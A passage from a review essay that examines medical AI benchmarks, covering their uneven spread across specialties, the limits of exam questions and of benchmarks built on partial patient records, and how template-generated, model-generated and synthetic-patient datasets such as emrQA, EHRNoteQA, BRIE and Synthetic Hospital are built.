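Fleming and colleagues also complained that many benchmarks covered a single specialty. The 2020 catalogue supports this complaint, since 11 of its 18 directly relevant benchmarks concerned images that radiologists and pathologists read. Studies of language models have also been spread unevenly across specialties. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record Applications* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 196 studies that ran these models on real patient records. Just over a quarter were in radiology, and oncology was next, with 10.7%.

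Lee and colleagues reviewed 142 studies, including exam tests. Internal medicine was the most common specialty, at 16%, followed by radiology and ophthalmology at about 11% each. Only one study was in family medicine and one in paediatrics, though another 19 did not belong to any specialty. *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies of tools that patients might use themselves. Ophthalmology was the most common specialty, ahead of gastroenterology and ear, nose and throat surgery. Neither ranking matches the number of patients each specialty sees, and family medicine barely appears, although researchers had been recording family doctors' questions since the 1990s.

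The type of test also varies from one specialty to another:

- In orthopaedics, 31 of 60 studies used standardised questions, mostly from training or board exams, and only three looked at documentation, according to *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery*.
- *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 45 of 187 studies used real patient data. Another 48 did not describe their data well enough for the reviewers to tell.
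- In infectious disease, 21 of 31 studies used invented or hand-picked cases, according to *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*.

A result from one specialty may not hold in another because their records differ. PadChest and IU X-Ray, two of the benchmarks in the 2020 catalogue, consist of chest X-rays and radiologists' descriptions of them. A typical description is a few words long, might mention fluid around the lung, and concerns one examination. Most of what a system needs to write it is in the image. An oncologist's question about which drugs a patient has already tried may depend on years of letters, scans and prescriptions. In intensive care, important changes can happen within hours. Psychiatrists rely more on what patients say about themselves and less on scans and blood tests.

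Clinicians' needs also differ by specialty. In the review by Du and colleagues, 28 of the 51 radiology studies involved documentation, while the most common task in emergency medicine was decision support, such as suggesting a diagnosis or treatment. Across all specialties, only 11 of the 196 studies involved summarising records. A model's ability to write good X-ray reports is therefore little evidence of whether it could summarise a cancer patient's history.

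A benchmark from a single specialty can still be useful. A hospital that wants software for its radiologists should test it on radiology, but the score doesn't measure progress in medicine as a whole.

Broad benchmarks cover more specialties but can have too few questions in each to measure accuracy precisely. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* also uses Real-POCQi, a set of 620 questions that practising US doctors submitted to OpenEvidence, an online medical question-answering service. The questions cover 30 specialties, with an average of about 21 questions in each. If a model answered 17 of 21 questions correctly, its true accuracy in that specialty could plausibly be from about 60% to 92%. The overall score would be much more precise, but it could hide a serious weakness in one specialty.

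The complaint about single specialties was fairer in 2023 than it is now. Most of the benchmarks Gong and colleagues reviewed appeared after that year, and several of the new ones are broad. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 simulated conversations, and 262 doctors from 26 specialties helped write the scoring criteria. Narrow benchmarks still appear, such as DentalBench and MENTAT, which has 203 questions on mental health.

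### The case for exam questions

Exam-style benchmarks became popular partly because they take little work to build. The questions and answers already exist, and examiners have tested many of them on thousands of candidates. For tasks based on patient records, clinicians have to write the reference answers chart by chart. Exam questions also contain no private patient data, so anyone can download them and check a published score. Alaa and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of these benchmarks, agree that the field needs public tests of some kind. Measuring how useful a model is in practice usually means installing it in a health system, which most researchers cannot do.

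A fixed set of questions also allows fair comparisons between models tested under the same conditions, because the difference between their scores does not depend on which patients each model was given. In the exam studies that Lee and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5 averaged 58% and GPT-4 averaged 76%. These averages are rough because the studies used different exams, but the difference was large enough to suggest a real gain in medical knowledge.

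Licensing exams from different countries extend such comparisons to other languages and health systems. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* covers 41 studies of exams from countries including Saudi Arabia, Chile and China. A hospital in Chile can learn something from a model's score on the Chilean exam that it could not learn from MedQA. However, scores from different exams cannot be compared directly, because 80% on an easy exam may show less knowledge than 70% on a hard one.

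Lee and colleagues also argue that users can trust a model in medical settings only if it matches humans on tests of knowledge and reasoning. This argument has some merit even for work with patient records. A woman's notes may list atorvastatin without the word "statin", so a model must identify the drug as a statin to answer whether she has ever taken one. A model that fails a licensing exam badly is likely to miss many such connections.

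The argument supports using exams as a pass-or-fail minimum standard more than using them to rank models that already score close to the top. Some useful tools don't need to meet that standard. Software that finds a patient's last potassium result or books a follow-up appointment can do its job without knowing how to treat syphilis.

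## Benchmarks built on part of the patient record

Benchmarks made from real patient records avoid some of the weaknesses of exam questions, but most give the model only a small part of each record. A model that answers questions well from a two-page summary may do much worse when it has to find the same facts among hundreds of notes.

### The size of a full record

A hospital record grows with every contact between the patient and the staff, even a phone call. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 976 pregnant women at one hospital. Most of the records cover only about six months, but by the time of a clinical decision they held an average of 479 laboratory results, 82 vital-sign measurements, 25 notes, six ultrasound reports and three medication records.

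Older and sicker patients have far more text in their records. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes that emergency doctors at a Wisconsin health system could open when a patient arrived. The median rose from five notes in 2006 to 359 in 2022, or about 59,000 words and 98,000 tokens. Nearly one patient in five had notes longer than *Moby-Dick*, while about 6% had none. The count excludes laboratory and radiology reports and anything written at other hospitals, so the full records are larger. But staff copy old text into new notes, so the amount of distinct information grows more slowly than the word count.

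Emergency doctors often see three or more new patients an hour, so they can spend only a few minutes on each record. Software that reads the whole record could help them a great deal, but a benchmark made from one document can't measure that benefit.

### What the datasets keep

Most datasets of questions about patient records use a single note or report, or at most a few discharge summaries, according to *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025). One of them, RadQA, has 3,074 questions that physicians wrote about radiology reports.

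Many of the documents come from MIMIC, a family of databases with records from one US medical centre. MIMIC-III covers intensive care, and MIMIC-IV adds other hospital admissions and emergency visits. Bardhan and colleagues found 25 datasets of questions about health records published up to September 2023. Most of the datasets on structured data used MIMIC-III, and most of those on notes used MIMIC-III or texts from the n2c2 contests. A good score on such a dataset mainly reflects how well a model handles records of seriously ill patients written in one hospital's style, and gives little evidence of how well it would handle records of years of visits to a family doctor.

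Privacy law is the main reason for this concentration. MIMIC's records have had names and other identifying details removed, and researchers can use them under a licence. The terms of access also affect which models researchers test. AlMannaa and colleagues ran only open-weight models, which they could use without sending patient data to an outside company.

Cost is another reason, because the clinicians who write and check the answers have more to read in a longer record.

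Until recently, models also could not process much text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues had to cut even single discharge summaries to a sentence or a 512-token passage before giving them to their models. GPT-4 Turbo, released the following year, had a window of 128,000 tokens. That would hold the median Wisconsin patient's notes, but a quarter of the patients had more than twice as much text.

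Newer benchmarks retain some of these practices. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) still uses discharge summaries, but a system has to answer a series of questions about several of them. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from MIMIC-IV, but the model has to look up facts with software tools and question a simulated patient.

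### DiSCQ: questions prompted by a discharge summary

Lehman and colleagues collected questions from medical experts into a dataset called DiSCQ. The experts, who ranged from senior medical students to practising doctors, read 114 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and marked the words that prompted each question, called the trigger. In one summary, the word "hypothyroidism" prompted the question "Maintenance medications?"

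Questions did not need to have an answer in the record. Two people reading the same summary rarely marked the same words (Cohen's kappa was 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The low score overstates their disagreement, since different words can prompt the same question. One reader marked a high blood pressure reading and another marked the diagnosis of hypertension, but both wanted to know the patient's usual blood pressure.

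A physician on the team then judged where a doctor would look for the answers to 100 of the questions: only in the notes and other free text for 56, only in structured data for 20, in both for 21, and outside the record for three. A simple search program found more than half of its answers outside the summary, in nursing notes, radiology and heart-test reports, and earlier summaries. The program fully answered only 7.5% of the experts' questions. The team checked 50 of its failures and found that the record contained an answer in 36% of them.

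DiSCQ's contributors therefore read only a narrow part of the record, but their questions ranged much more widely. The main gap is that they could not ask about events the summary left out entirely. DiSCQ also has no reference answers, so it shows what doctors ask but cannot be used to score a model's replies.

### ArchEHR-QA: patients' questions and short excerpts

ArchEHR-QA has answers, but its questions come from patients and their families. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) took posts from a public health forum and matched each one to a MIMIC discharge summary for a different patient with a similar case. Where details clashed, they edited the post, for example by changing "mother" to "father".

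In one of the 134 cases, someone asks why surgeons operated on their 59-year-old father's aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. A clinician turned each post into a short question and wrote an answer of about 75 words. Annotators labelled every sentence of the accompanying text as essential, supplementary or not relevant. In the aneurysm case, two sentences are essential because they report that the artery had ruptured and that surgeons repaired it immediately.

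These labels let researchers check a model's evidence as well as its answer. In the best run, about 57% of the sentences Llama 4 cited were essential, and it cited just under half of all the essential sentences. In one of its worst answers, it said the note gave no particular order for taking the medicines, although the note described a dexamethasone taper, in which the steroid dose is reduced in steps.

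However, the search is far easier than it would be in a hospital. Soni and Demner-Fushman removed every paragraph that contained nothing relevant, leaving excerpts averaging 381 words. The median Wisconsin patient's notes were about 150 times as long. The model must still sort through the excerpts, because just over half of the remaining sentences are irrelevant, but someone has already found the right document and the right part of it. The 2026 edition has 167 cases and scores the choice of supporting sentences as a separate task, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a report by one of the competing teams.

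### What a partial record leaves out

BRIE, a benchmark made from the notes of 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each, shows some of the difficulties of a full record. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions a doctor might ask when admitting the patient. Physicians checked the questions and answers, and 508 remained.

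Nearly half of the questions require facts from several encounters. One is about the earlier rashes, and their treatment, of a stem cell transplant patient with a worsening rash on the face. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed to mention that clotrimazole and metronidazole had helped before. They also left out that the patient's chronic rash varied with the dose of the cancer drug ponatinib.

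Other questions depend on change over time. When asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attacks in December 2020 and May 2022. It omitted two later admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor who read only the model's answer could be too quick to diagnose another attack. A benchmark built on a single summary from May 2022 could not have tested for this mistake.

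Irrelevant and repeated text also causes errors. Claude Opus 4.7 had the documents it needed to answer a question about a patient's last urinary infection, but it mixed up separate admissions and missed the report that named the bacterium. When a search program gave the model only the passages most relevant to the question, the model found both the bacterium and the antibiotics used to treat it.

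Bardhan and colleagues also warn that records contain inconsistent information, and notes can conflict with coded data. Suppose a doctor's note says to withhold a blood thinner because of a bleeding risk, but the medication table still lists it as active. A model that reads only the table would report that the patient is taking the drug. BRIE cannot test how models handle such conflicts because it contains only notes, and most other datasets also use either notes or tables, not both.

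Finally, the answer may not be in the record. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to a Japanese hospital's live database and tested it on eight patients. The model was almost perfect at simple lookups, such as a patient's latest weight. But in one case where the antibiotic data were unavailable, it reported two antibiotics that appeared only as examples in its instructions. A benchmark in which every question has an answer, as exam questions do, would miss this error.

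### Experiments with more and less of the record

Several teams have measured these effects by asking the same questions while changing how much of the record the model is given. AlMannaa and colleagues used four conditions: no notes, only the notes known to contain the answer, only the patient's other notes, and all the notes. On open-ended questions that draw on several discharge summaries, Qwen2.5 32B scored 76 out of 100 for correctness with only the relevant notes, 68 with all the notes, 26 with only the other notes, and less than 1 with no notes.

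When the same questions had answer options, however, the model chose correctly 58% of the time without seeing any notes, and about 90% of the time with either the relevant notes or all of them. Answer options can let a model score points without reading the record, and can also hide the difficulty of searching a longer one.

Xiang and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,500 multiple-choice decisions about pregnant patients. Each model answered from the key evidence alone, from that day's records, and from the full history up to that point. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) reports a third experiment, which compared the full history with its most recent part and with retrieved passages. In retrieval, a program searches the record and gives the model only the text that best matches the question. The table shows one model from each experiment.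 Scores are out of 100 and comparable only within a row.

| Experiment and model | Relevant evidence only | Recent part | Full history | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlMannaa and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B, records over 8,000 tokens | 74 | – | 63 | 73 (best setting) |
| Xiang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 67 | 69 | – |
| Akinrele and colleagues, GLM-4 9B, answerable questions | – | 45 | 63 | 65 |

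In Xiang's experiment, models did best when someone had already picked out the evidence, as the makers of partial-record benchmarks do. All but one of the 17 models scored at least ten percentage points lower when they had to find the evidence in the full history. Gemini 3 Flash got 31% of the decisions wrong from the full history and 21% when given the evidence, so most of its errors would probably remain even if it could search the record perfectly.

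Akinrele and colleagues report a much larger advantage for retrieval than the table suggests. On average, four small models got 63% of answerable questions right with the best retrieval method and 45% with the full history. Most of that gap comes from Mistral 7B, which produced a valid answer to only 179 of 1,000 questions when given the full history. Without Mistral, the averages are about 62% and 57%. The histories came from *MedLoCoMo* (2026), which turns hospital records into long conversations, so they lack much of the mess of real notes.

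BRIE is a better test of real notes and stronger models. Cahoon and colleagues measured recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, 78%, when given as many recent notes as fit in its context window. Across the models, retrieving passages by meaning gave equal or better recall with 69% fewer tokens. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that retrieval would cut the cost of running the benchmark with Claude Opus 4.7 by 86%.

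Retrieval does not suit every question. For 41 questions about change over time in longer records, AlMannaa and colleagues found that the full history gave the better answer 54% of the time and retrieval 37%. Retrieval can pull out individual passages but lose the sequence of events between them. Letting the model control the search was the best method in Xiang's experiment, but in BRIE, where the model could search only by keyword, it did no better than matching by meaning.

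### Whether longer context windows have solved the problem

Longer context windows have solved one part of the problem by letting models read more of each record. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared accuracy on short and long records, up to about 27,000 tokens. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 96% on the shortest quarter of records to 94% on the longest quarter. Accuracy for Llama-Poro-2 70B, whose window was too small for the longest records, fell from 93% to 6%. GPT-4 also did worse on MedAlign when it could read less of each record.

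A few records are still too large for any model in these experiments to read in full. In BRIE, 63 of the 508 questions depend on evidence more than 180,000 tokens back in the record, and the oldest evidence is about seven million tokens back. On those 63 questions, recall fell by 16 percentage points when models read as many recent notes as would fit, but it did not fall significantly when they used retrieval.

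For most patients, the record now fits in the model's context window, and the main difficulty is selecting the right facts. The pregnancy histories averaged about 31,000 tokens, well within the window of every model that Xiang and colleagues tested, but accuracy still fell as the histories grew longer. Many of those models were small or low-cost, and stronger ones may lose less accuracy. But even in the best result on BRIE, about a fifth of the expected facts were missing.

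Some of those omissions may reflect differences of opinion about what a good answer should include. When Cahoon and colleagues accepted several valid readings of a question and scored each answer against the most favourable one, average recall rose by 12 percentage points, but the models still left facts out.

Omissions are also hard to detect. In a sample of BRIE answers, the record supported 99.2% of the models' statements, so a doctor who verified each statement would find almost nothing wrong. To find what is missing, the doctor would have to read the rest of the record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Benchmark makers face the same problem, because a reviewer can confirm a listed fact by opening one note but would have to read hundreds to be sure the list is complete.

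Unanswerable questions are hard for the same reason. Akinrele and colleagues included 286 questions that a model should reject because their premise is false or unsupported. With the full history, the four models rejected them only 15% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the retrieval method that did best on answerable questions. Larger models may do better, but a longer context window alone does not enable a model to recognise that something is absent.

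### Tasks for which one document is enough

A benchmark made from one document is a fair test when clinicians would also work from that document. For example, a family doctor may receive little more than the discharge summary after a patient leaves hospital, and needs to know which medicines changed and which tests are still due. Extracting this information from the summary is a realistic task for a model. So is drafting a reply to a patient's question about a hospital stay, as long as the summary covers what the patient asked.

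Radiology reports are another good case, because a doctor may want to know whether a report mentions a fracture or recommends another scan, and the patient's other notes are usually irrelevant to that. In the experiment by AlMannaa and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B scored 68 on RadQA whether it was given the report alone or all the patient's notes.

The DiSCQ questions show that even at handover, clinicians can need more information than the discharge summary contains. Giving a model a finished discharge summary is also a poor test of whether it could write one, because the summary's author has already decided which events of the hospital stay matter.

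## Questions made from templates or generated by a model

Medical experts wrote DiSCQ's 2,029 questions by hand. emrQA, released four years earlier, has 455,837 questions with answers about 2,425 clinical notes, and a program produced nearly all of the questions by filling in templates. Newer benchmarks use language models to write the questions and, in one case, much of the patients' records. These methods save clinicians a great deal of time, but they can produce questions that no clinician would ask.

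### How emrQA works

*emrQA* (Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues, 2018) started from questions that people had written. A poll of physicians at the Veterans Administration about what they often want to know from a record gave 976 questions. Another 15 came from an observational study, and a team of "medical experts" had written 5,696 while reading 71 patients' records. The experts were probably medical students, since *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018) describes a dataset with the same numbers of questions and records, for which eleven medical students wrote the questions.

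Software then replaced the medical terms in each question with slots, so "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of [medication]?" Experts corrected the results, leaving 680 templates that kept the original misspellings and abbreviations.

Next, a physician gave each template a logical form, which states the question in a code that a program can match to data. The form for the dosage template is `MedicationEvent(|medication|)[dosage=x]`. It refers to an event in which the patient receives the named drug, and `x` stands for the missing dose. Templates that mean the same thing share a form, such as "How was the [problem] managed?" and "What treatments for [problem] has this patient tried?" The 680 templates share 94 forms, an average of about seven wordings per form.

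The answers came from the n2c2 contests, where experts had already labelled the drugs, doses, diseases and tests in the notes, so nobody had to read the notes again to find them. In one note, the labels link the drug nitroglycerin to a dose of 40 mg. The program puts the drug's name into the template's slot to make "What is the dosage of Nitroglycerin?" and takes 40 mg from the linked label. It also returns the whole line of the note, because a doctor may need the context.

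A few templates can produce a large dataset this way. If a note lists ten drugs with their doses, one dosage template yields ten questions, and seven wordings of that template yield 70. Templates that ask how long the patient took each drug, and why, add more. The 261 notes with medication labels produced 255,908 questions, or almost 1,000 per note.

The method can answer questions only about what the contest experts had labelled. For example, emrQA has no answer to "How much does the patient smoke?" because nobody had labelled the amount. Only 53% of its question types have answers.

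The terms that fill the slots also come from the note. If the note lists atorvastatin, the emrQA question will be about atorvastatin, whereas a clinician might ask about statins in general. Using the same word as the note makes the answer much easier to find.

### How much of emrQA a model needs

Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, studied the two largest parts of emrQA, one on medications and the other on relations between problems, tests and treatments. They trained DocReader, a program that finds the passage in a text that answers a question, on samples of each part. It did about as well with 20% of the medication questions, or 5% of the relation questions, as with the full training sets. Most of the other questions added little because they repeated the same patterns.

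Many of the answers were also faulty. Medical experts selected their own answers to 50 questions from each part. In the relations part, 92% of emrQA's answers matched theirs exactly, but in the medication part only 26% did. emrQA's answers are whole lines copied from the notes, and many of the medication notes break sentences across lines. For a question about the antibiotic Flagyl, the right answer was that it had replaced clindamycin. emrQA's answer left out clindamycin and included part of a sentence about the patient having no fever. Most of the mismatches were less serious, and two reviewers gave the medication answers an average of 3.9 out of 5 for quality.

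Faulty answers in a benchmark also limit how much progress a higher score can show. Yue and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with emrQA's medication answers. Experts scored 75 and DocReader scored 70. A model that scored much higher than the experts would mainly be reproducing emrQA's mistakes.

The share of questions that need medical knowledge is harder to determine. Pampari and colleagues labelled 105 examples and judged that 39% needed medical or general knowledge. Yue's team examined 100 of DocReader's wrong answers and found that only 2% might have come from a lack of such knowledge. Because the 2% is a share of errors, it can't be compared directly with the 39% or taken to mean that the remaining questions need no medical knowledge. DocReader may have learned some of the necessary associations in training.

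The wording of the answers is better evidence that the questions are easy. In the samples of 50, 96% of the medication answers and all of the relation answers contained the key phrase from the question. A program can find such answers by matching words, without knowing what the drug is for.

To test this further, medical experts wrote 50 new questions about notes from MIMIC-III. DocReader had scored 95 on emrQA's relation questions. It scored 72 on new questions that fitted emrQA's templates, 57 on paraphrases and 35 on new kinds of questions, such as which chemotherapy drugs a patient was receiving. Each group had only 12 to 21 questions, so the scores are rough. The drop from 95 to 72 must have come from the unfamiliar notes and medical terms, because the templates were the same. The later drops suggest that DocReader had learned emrQA's patterns more than how to read notes. Today's language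 models have seen far more varied text and may not fail in the same way, but emrQA is still repetitive.

### Templates in the follow-up dataset

*CliniQG4QA* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), by some of the same researchers, introduced a larger test set to measure how well programs trained on emrQA handle notes from a different hospital. Three clinical experts were given 36 MIMIC-III notes and could ask any question that a passage in the note would answer. They also saw suggestions from question-writing models trained on emrQA and could keep any that sounded natural. They kept 975 suggestions and wrote another 312 questions themselves.

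Lehman and colleagues later checked 100 of the suggested questions and found that 96% were emrQA templates with the slots filled. In a sample of 100 questions that the experts had written themselves, the share was 54%. Weighting the two samples by group size gives about 86% for the whole dataset. Other researchers, including Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024) in *EHRNoteQA*, have applied the 96% figure to all the questions.

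The 54% is more surprising, because those experts could have used any wording they liked. The suggestions on the screen may have influenced them. Lehman and colleagues suspect that the experts also chose the answer first and wrote a question to fit it, since 75% of their questions contained the same key phrases as the answer. In DiSCQ, where questions did not need an answer, only 22% of sampled questions fitted an emrQA template, and most of those were the name of a problem or test followed by a question mark.

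Family doctors often phrase their questions about doses in much the same way, so a question that follows a template can still be realistic. The larger problem with emrQA is that it includes a question about the dose of every labelled drug, whether or not anyone caring for the patient would need to know it.

### GPT-4 drafts that clinicians edited

A language model can write questions that no template covers. For EHRNoteQA, GPT-4 read the discharge summaries of 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, one to three per patient. For each patient, it wrote a question that a clinician might ask, a correct answer and four wrong options. Some questions require comparing hospital stays, for example to find how a patient's medication changed between them.

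Three clinicians then reviewed the drafts. They removed 38 questions that were unimportant or worded in a way no physician would use. One of these began "Can we conclude that the patient presented any positive leukocyte". Of the 962 questions they kept, they edited 206. They also changed 338 answers, some because GPT-4 had made a mistake or left something out, and others only because the question had changed.

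Kweon and colleagues tested 27 models. On the shorter records, GPT-4 got 97% of the questions right when they were multiple-choice and 91% when it had to write the answer. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, got 66% and 59%. The benchmark therefore had little room left to measure progress among the best models in 2024. GPT-4 had also drafted the questions and graded the answers, which could have raised its score. Clinicians who graded 270 of the answers mostly agreed with GPT-4's grades.

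Kweon and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark ranks models in the same order as clinicians. Three clinicians graded 19 models' answers to questions from DiSCQ. The table shows how closely each benchmark's ranking matched the clinicians' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranges cover the results for the three clinicians.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with clinicians' grades |
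|---|---|
| EHRNoteQA, written answers | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| emrQA | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| MedQA | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| CliniQG4QA | 0.50 to 0.54 |

emrQA did about as well as MedQA or better, even though its questions came from templates. It also did better than CliniQG4QA, whose questions clinical experts had written or approved. With only 19 models, the smaller differences could be due to chance. DiSCQ and EHRNoteQA also both use discharge summaries from the same hospital, which may have helped EHRNoteQA.

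### A benchmark that its makers can regenerate

BRIE, the benchmark with a median of 400 notes per patient, uses a language model in a more controlled way. Cahoon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each patient's earlier notes into a dated list of facts. They then gave the model this list and the doctor's hospital admission note. The model wrote 15 questions that would be useful at admission and could be answered from the earlier facts, then selected the best ten.

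The admission note ties the questions to problems that a doctor was considering. If a patient arrives with stomach pain, the note provides a basis for the model to generate questions about earlier attacks of pancreatitis but not about an old ankle fracture.

Fifteen physicians judged 675 of the resulting question-answer pairs on 14 criteria, with two physicians reviewing each pair. They considered 84% of the questions clinically relevant but only 73% realistically phrased. They judged 92% of the answers consistent with the patient's chart and 90% complete. The final set consists of the 508 questions for which at least one reviewer accepted the answer, and both accepted it for only 308 of these. Cahoon and colleagues looked at a sample of the disagreements and found that most were about how much detail an answer should give.

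They then tested nine models. When the models were given as many recent notes as fit in their input, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 78% recall, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73% and GPT-5.4 72%. Three open-weight models each reached about 74%, while the low-cost Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reached 43%. On average, recall was 12 percentage points lower when the answer required facts from several encounters.

BRIE's instructions for writing questions ruled out vague requests such as "tell me about". This makes answers easier to score, because a good answer to each question should contain a limited set of facts. But summaries were the most common request to Duke's record-search tool, and many of those requests were open-ended. BRIE is a good test of whether a model can find particular facts in a long record, but it gives much less evidence about how well the model would decide what to include in a summary.

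### Patients made from exam questions

*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) goes further and invents the patients, starting from 7,003 practice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A language model, Kimi 2.5, listed the diagnoses and findings in each question, and a program matched them to standard medical codes. Another program then joined questions about people of the same sex and similar age who shared a diagnosis. This produced 1,268 patients from 5,602 of the questions, with each question serving as one visit.

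One patient's record combines three questions about men aged 52 or 58 with diabetes and kidney injury. He first comes to the emergency department with a perforated appendix and septic shock. Eight months later he has a diabetic crisis, and eight months after that he is in intensive care because he cannot breathe properly. Kimi wrote a personal profile for him, put the visits in order and rewrote parts of the later notes to mention earlier events. In the profile, his appendix has already been removed, which seems to conflict with the first visit unless the profile refers to the operation that followed.

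The true diagnoses are known because they are the correct answers to the three exam questions. The program set these diagnoses before Kimi wrote the profile and revised the notes.

To test whether the synthetic records looked real, Park and colleagues asked ten physicians to each read five of them and five real records from MIMIC-IV. The physicians identified the type correctly 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because with so few judgements their true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 63%. Park and colleagues had converted the real records to the same layout as the synthetic ones, shortened long charts and removed sections that would have given the answer away. The physicians therefore compared tidied excerpts and did not see the years of repeated and conflicting notes that make real charts hard to search.

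Park and colleagues tested ten models. The main test was to list a patient's diagnoses, with more weight for serious ones. Kimi 2.5 scored highest, with 0.73 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.3 with 0.70. On a smaller set of patients, the best model did about as well as the average of seven physicians, but the best physician scored 0.89. Kimi had generated much of the text in the records, so the researchers had GPT-5.3 rewrite the notes of 100 patients. Kimi's diagnosis score did not fall, which suggests that it had not benefited from reading its own style.

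Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on summaries, with 0.55. All ten models left out between 45% and 62% of the expected findings but almost never invented any. BRIE's results show the same pattern. The physicians averaged only 0.05 on summaries, so the scoring rule probably rewards something other than usefulness, such as a long list of findings that a doctor would leave out. A model's summary score is therefore weak evidence of how helpful a clinician would find the summary.

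### Three meanings of "synthetic"

People call all of these datasets "synthetic," but the word can mean three things. A question may be worded in a way no clinician would use, it may be about something no clinician would want to know about that patient, or the patient's record may be artificial. A dataset can be realistic in one of these respects and not in the others.

| Dataset | Wording | Choice of question | Record |
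|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA | Mostly realistic, from questions that people wrote | Artificial, set by the contest labels | Real notes |
| CliniQG4QA | Mostly emrQA patterns | Experts wrote or approved each question, but the note had to answer it | Real notes |
| EHRNoteQA | GPT-4's, with clinicians' edits | GPT-4's, with clinicians' approval | Real, but only discharge summaries |
| BRIE | 73% realistic before editing | A model's, based on a real admission; 84% relevant before filtering | Real and long, but without tables of results or medications |
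| Synthetic Hospital | Mostly standard instructions for each task | Tasks that its makers chose | Invented, and tidier than a real one |

The choice of question is the hardest of the three to check. Reviewers can read a question and say whether it sounds natural, or compare an invented chart with a real one. To judge the choice of question, they would need to know what a clinician would have asked without having seen that question.

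A physician's approval of a question does not show that a doctor would ask it in practice. A reviewer who sees a question about an old heart scan only has to decide whether the answer could be useful, and for a patient with chest pain it nearly always could. The doctor admitting that patient has a few minutes and has to choose from hundreds of possible questions. Many questions a reviewer would approve would never occur to that doctor or not seem worth the time.

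Approval of a question also doesn't show how often it comes up. In BRIE, the model was instructed to write questions about recent events, older events and combinations of several events, so the balance between them reflects the test's design. If clinicians rarely ask about older events, a model could get much better at those questions without saving clinicians much time.

A better check would be to have doctors write down their questions about a patient before they see the generated ones, and count how many match. Researchers could also compare a benchmark with the logs of a tool that clinicians already use.

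Some questions that nobody would ask still belong in a benchmark, because they test whether a tool could catch something a doctor has missed. A model given a patient's whole record can write them. Benchmarks should score them separately, because success on them is different from success on everyday requests.

### The case for generated data

The simplest argument for using invented patients is that it protects privacy. Synthetic Hospital contains no real patient's information, so anyone can download most of it. Researchers must sign an agreement and complete ethics training to use BRIE, and EHRNoteQA also requires approved access.

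Generated questions also allow larger tests, although a large test can still have little variety, as emrQA shows. A larger test is most useful when it has enough examples of something uncommon. BRIE has 232 questions that combine facts from several encounters, which is enough to show that models do worse on them.

Generating new questions can also help when a benchmark's answers leak. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in later models' training data, and a high score may then partly reflect memory. Cahoon and colleagues reran their generator on 100 patients admitted in 2026 and got 1,000 new questions without any further work by clinicians. Qwen 3.5 27B gave 70% of the expected facts on the new set and 73% on the original, so the new questions were about as difficult as the old ones. They may have been less relevant, because physicians had rejected some of the original questions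 and nobody filtered the new ones.

Synthetic Hospital deals with leaks differently, by keeping the answers for 268 patients secret. But those patients are based on exam questions from public material, so a model may already have seen the cases and answers in another form.

The strongest argument for invented patients is that the correct answer does not depend on what someone recorded. If a model reports that a real patient never had a heart attack, and the chart does not mention one, nobody can be sure whether the model is right or the chart is incomplete. Synthetic Hospital defines what is wrong with each patient, which makes it possible to tell a correct answer from a gap in the chart.

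Even so, the known answer covers only part of the patient's health. For the man with the perforated appendix, the list of correct diagnoses contains his three emergencies but not his diabetes, high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease. Naming those conditions doesn't change a model's score, although a doctor taking over his care would want them on the list.

Park and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not deliberately introduce gaps, contradictions or charting errors into the records. This leaves out one of the most useful experiments that invented patients allow, in which researchers who know the true diagnosis delete it from one note or contradict it in another, and test whether a model detects the omission or contradiction.

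## Benchmarks built from clinicians' own requests

MedAlign had clinicians write their own requests before they saw any patient records, instead of asking them to approve questions that a model had written. OpenAI has since built a benchmark from doctors' conversations with a chatbot, and Stanford's hospitals log what clinicians ask a tool that reads the patient record. Most of the answers are free text, so scoring them is much of the difficulty.

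### How MedAlign came together

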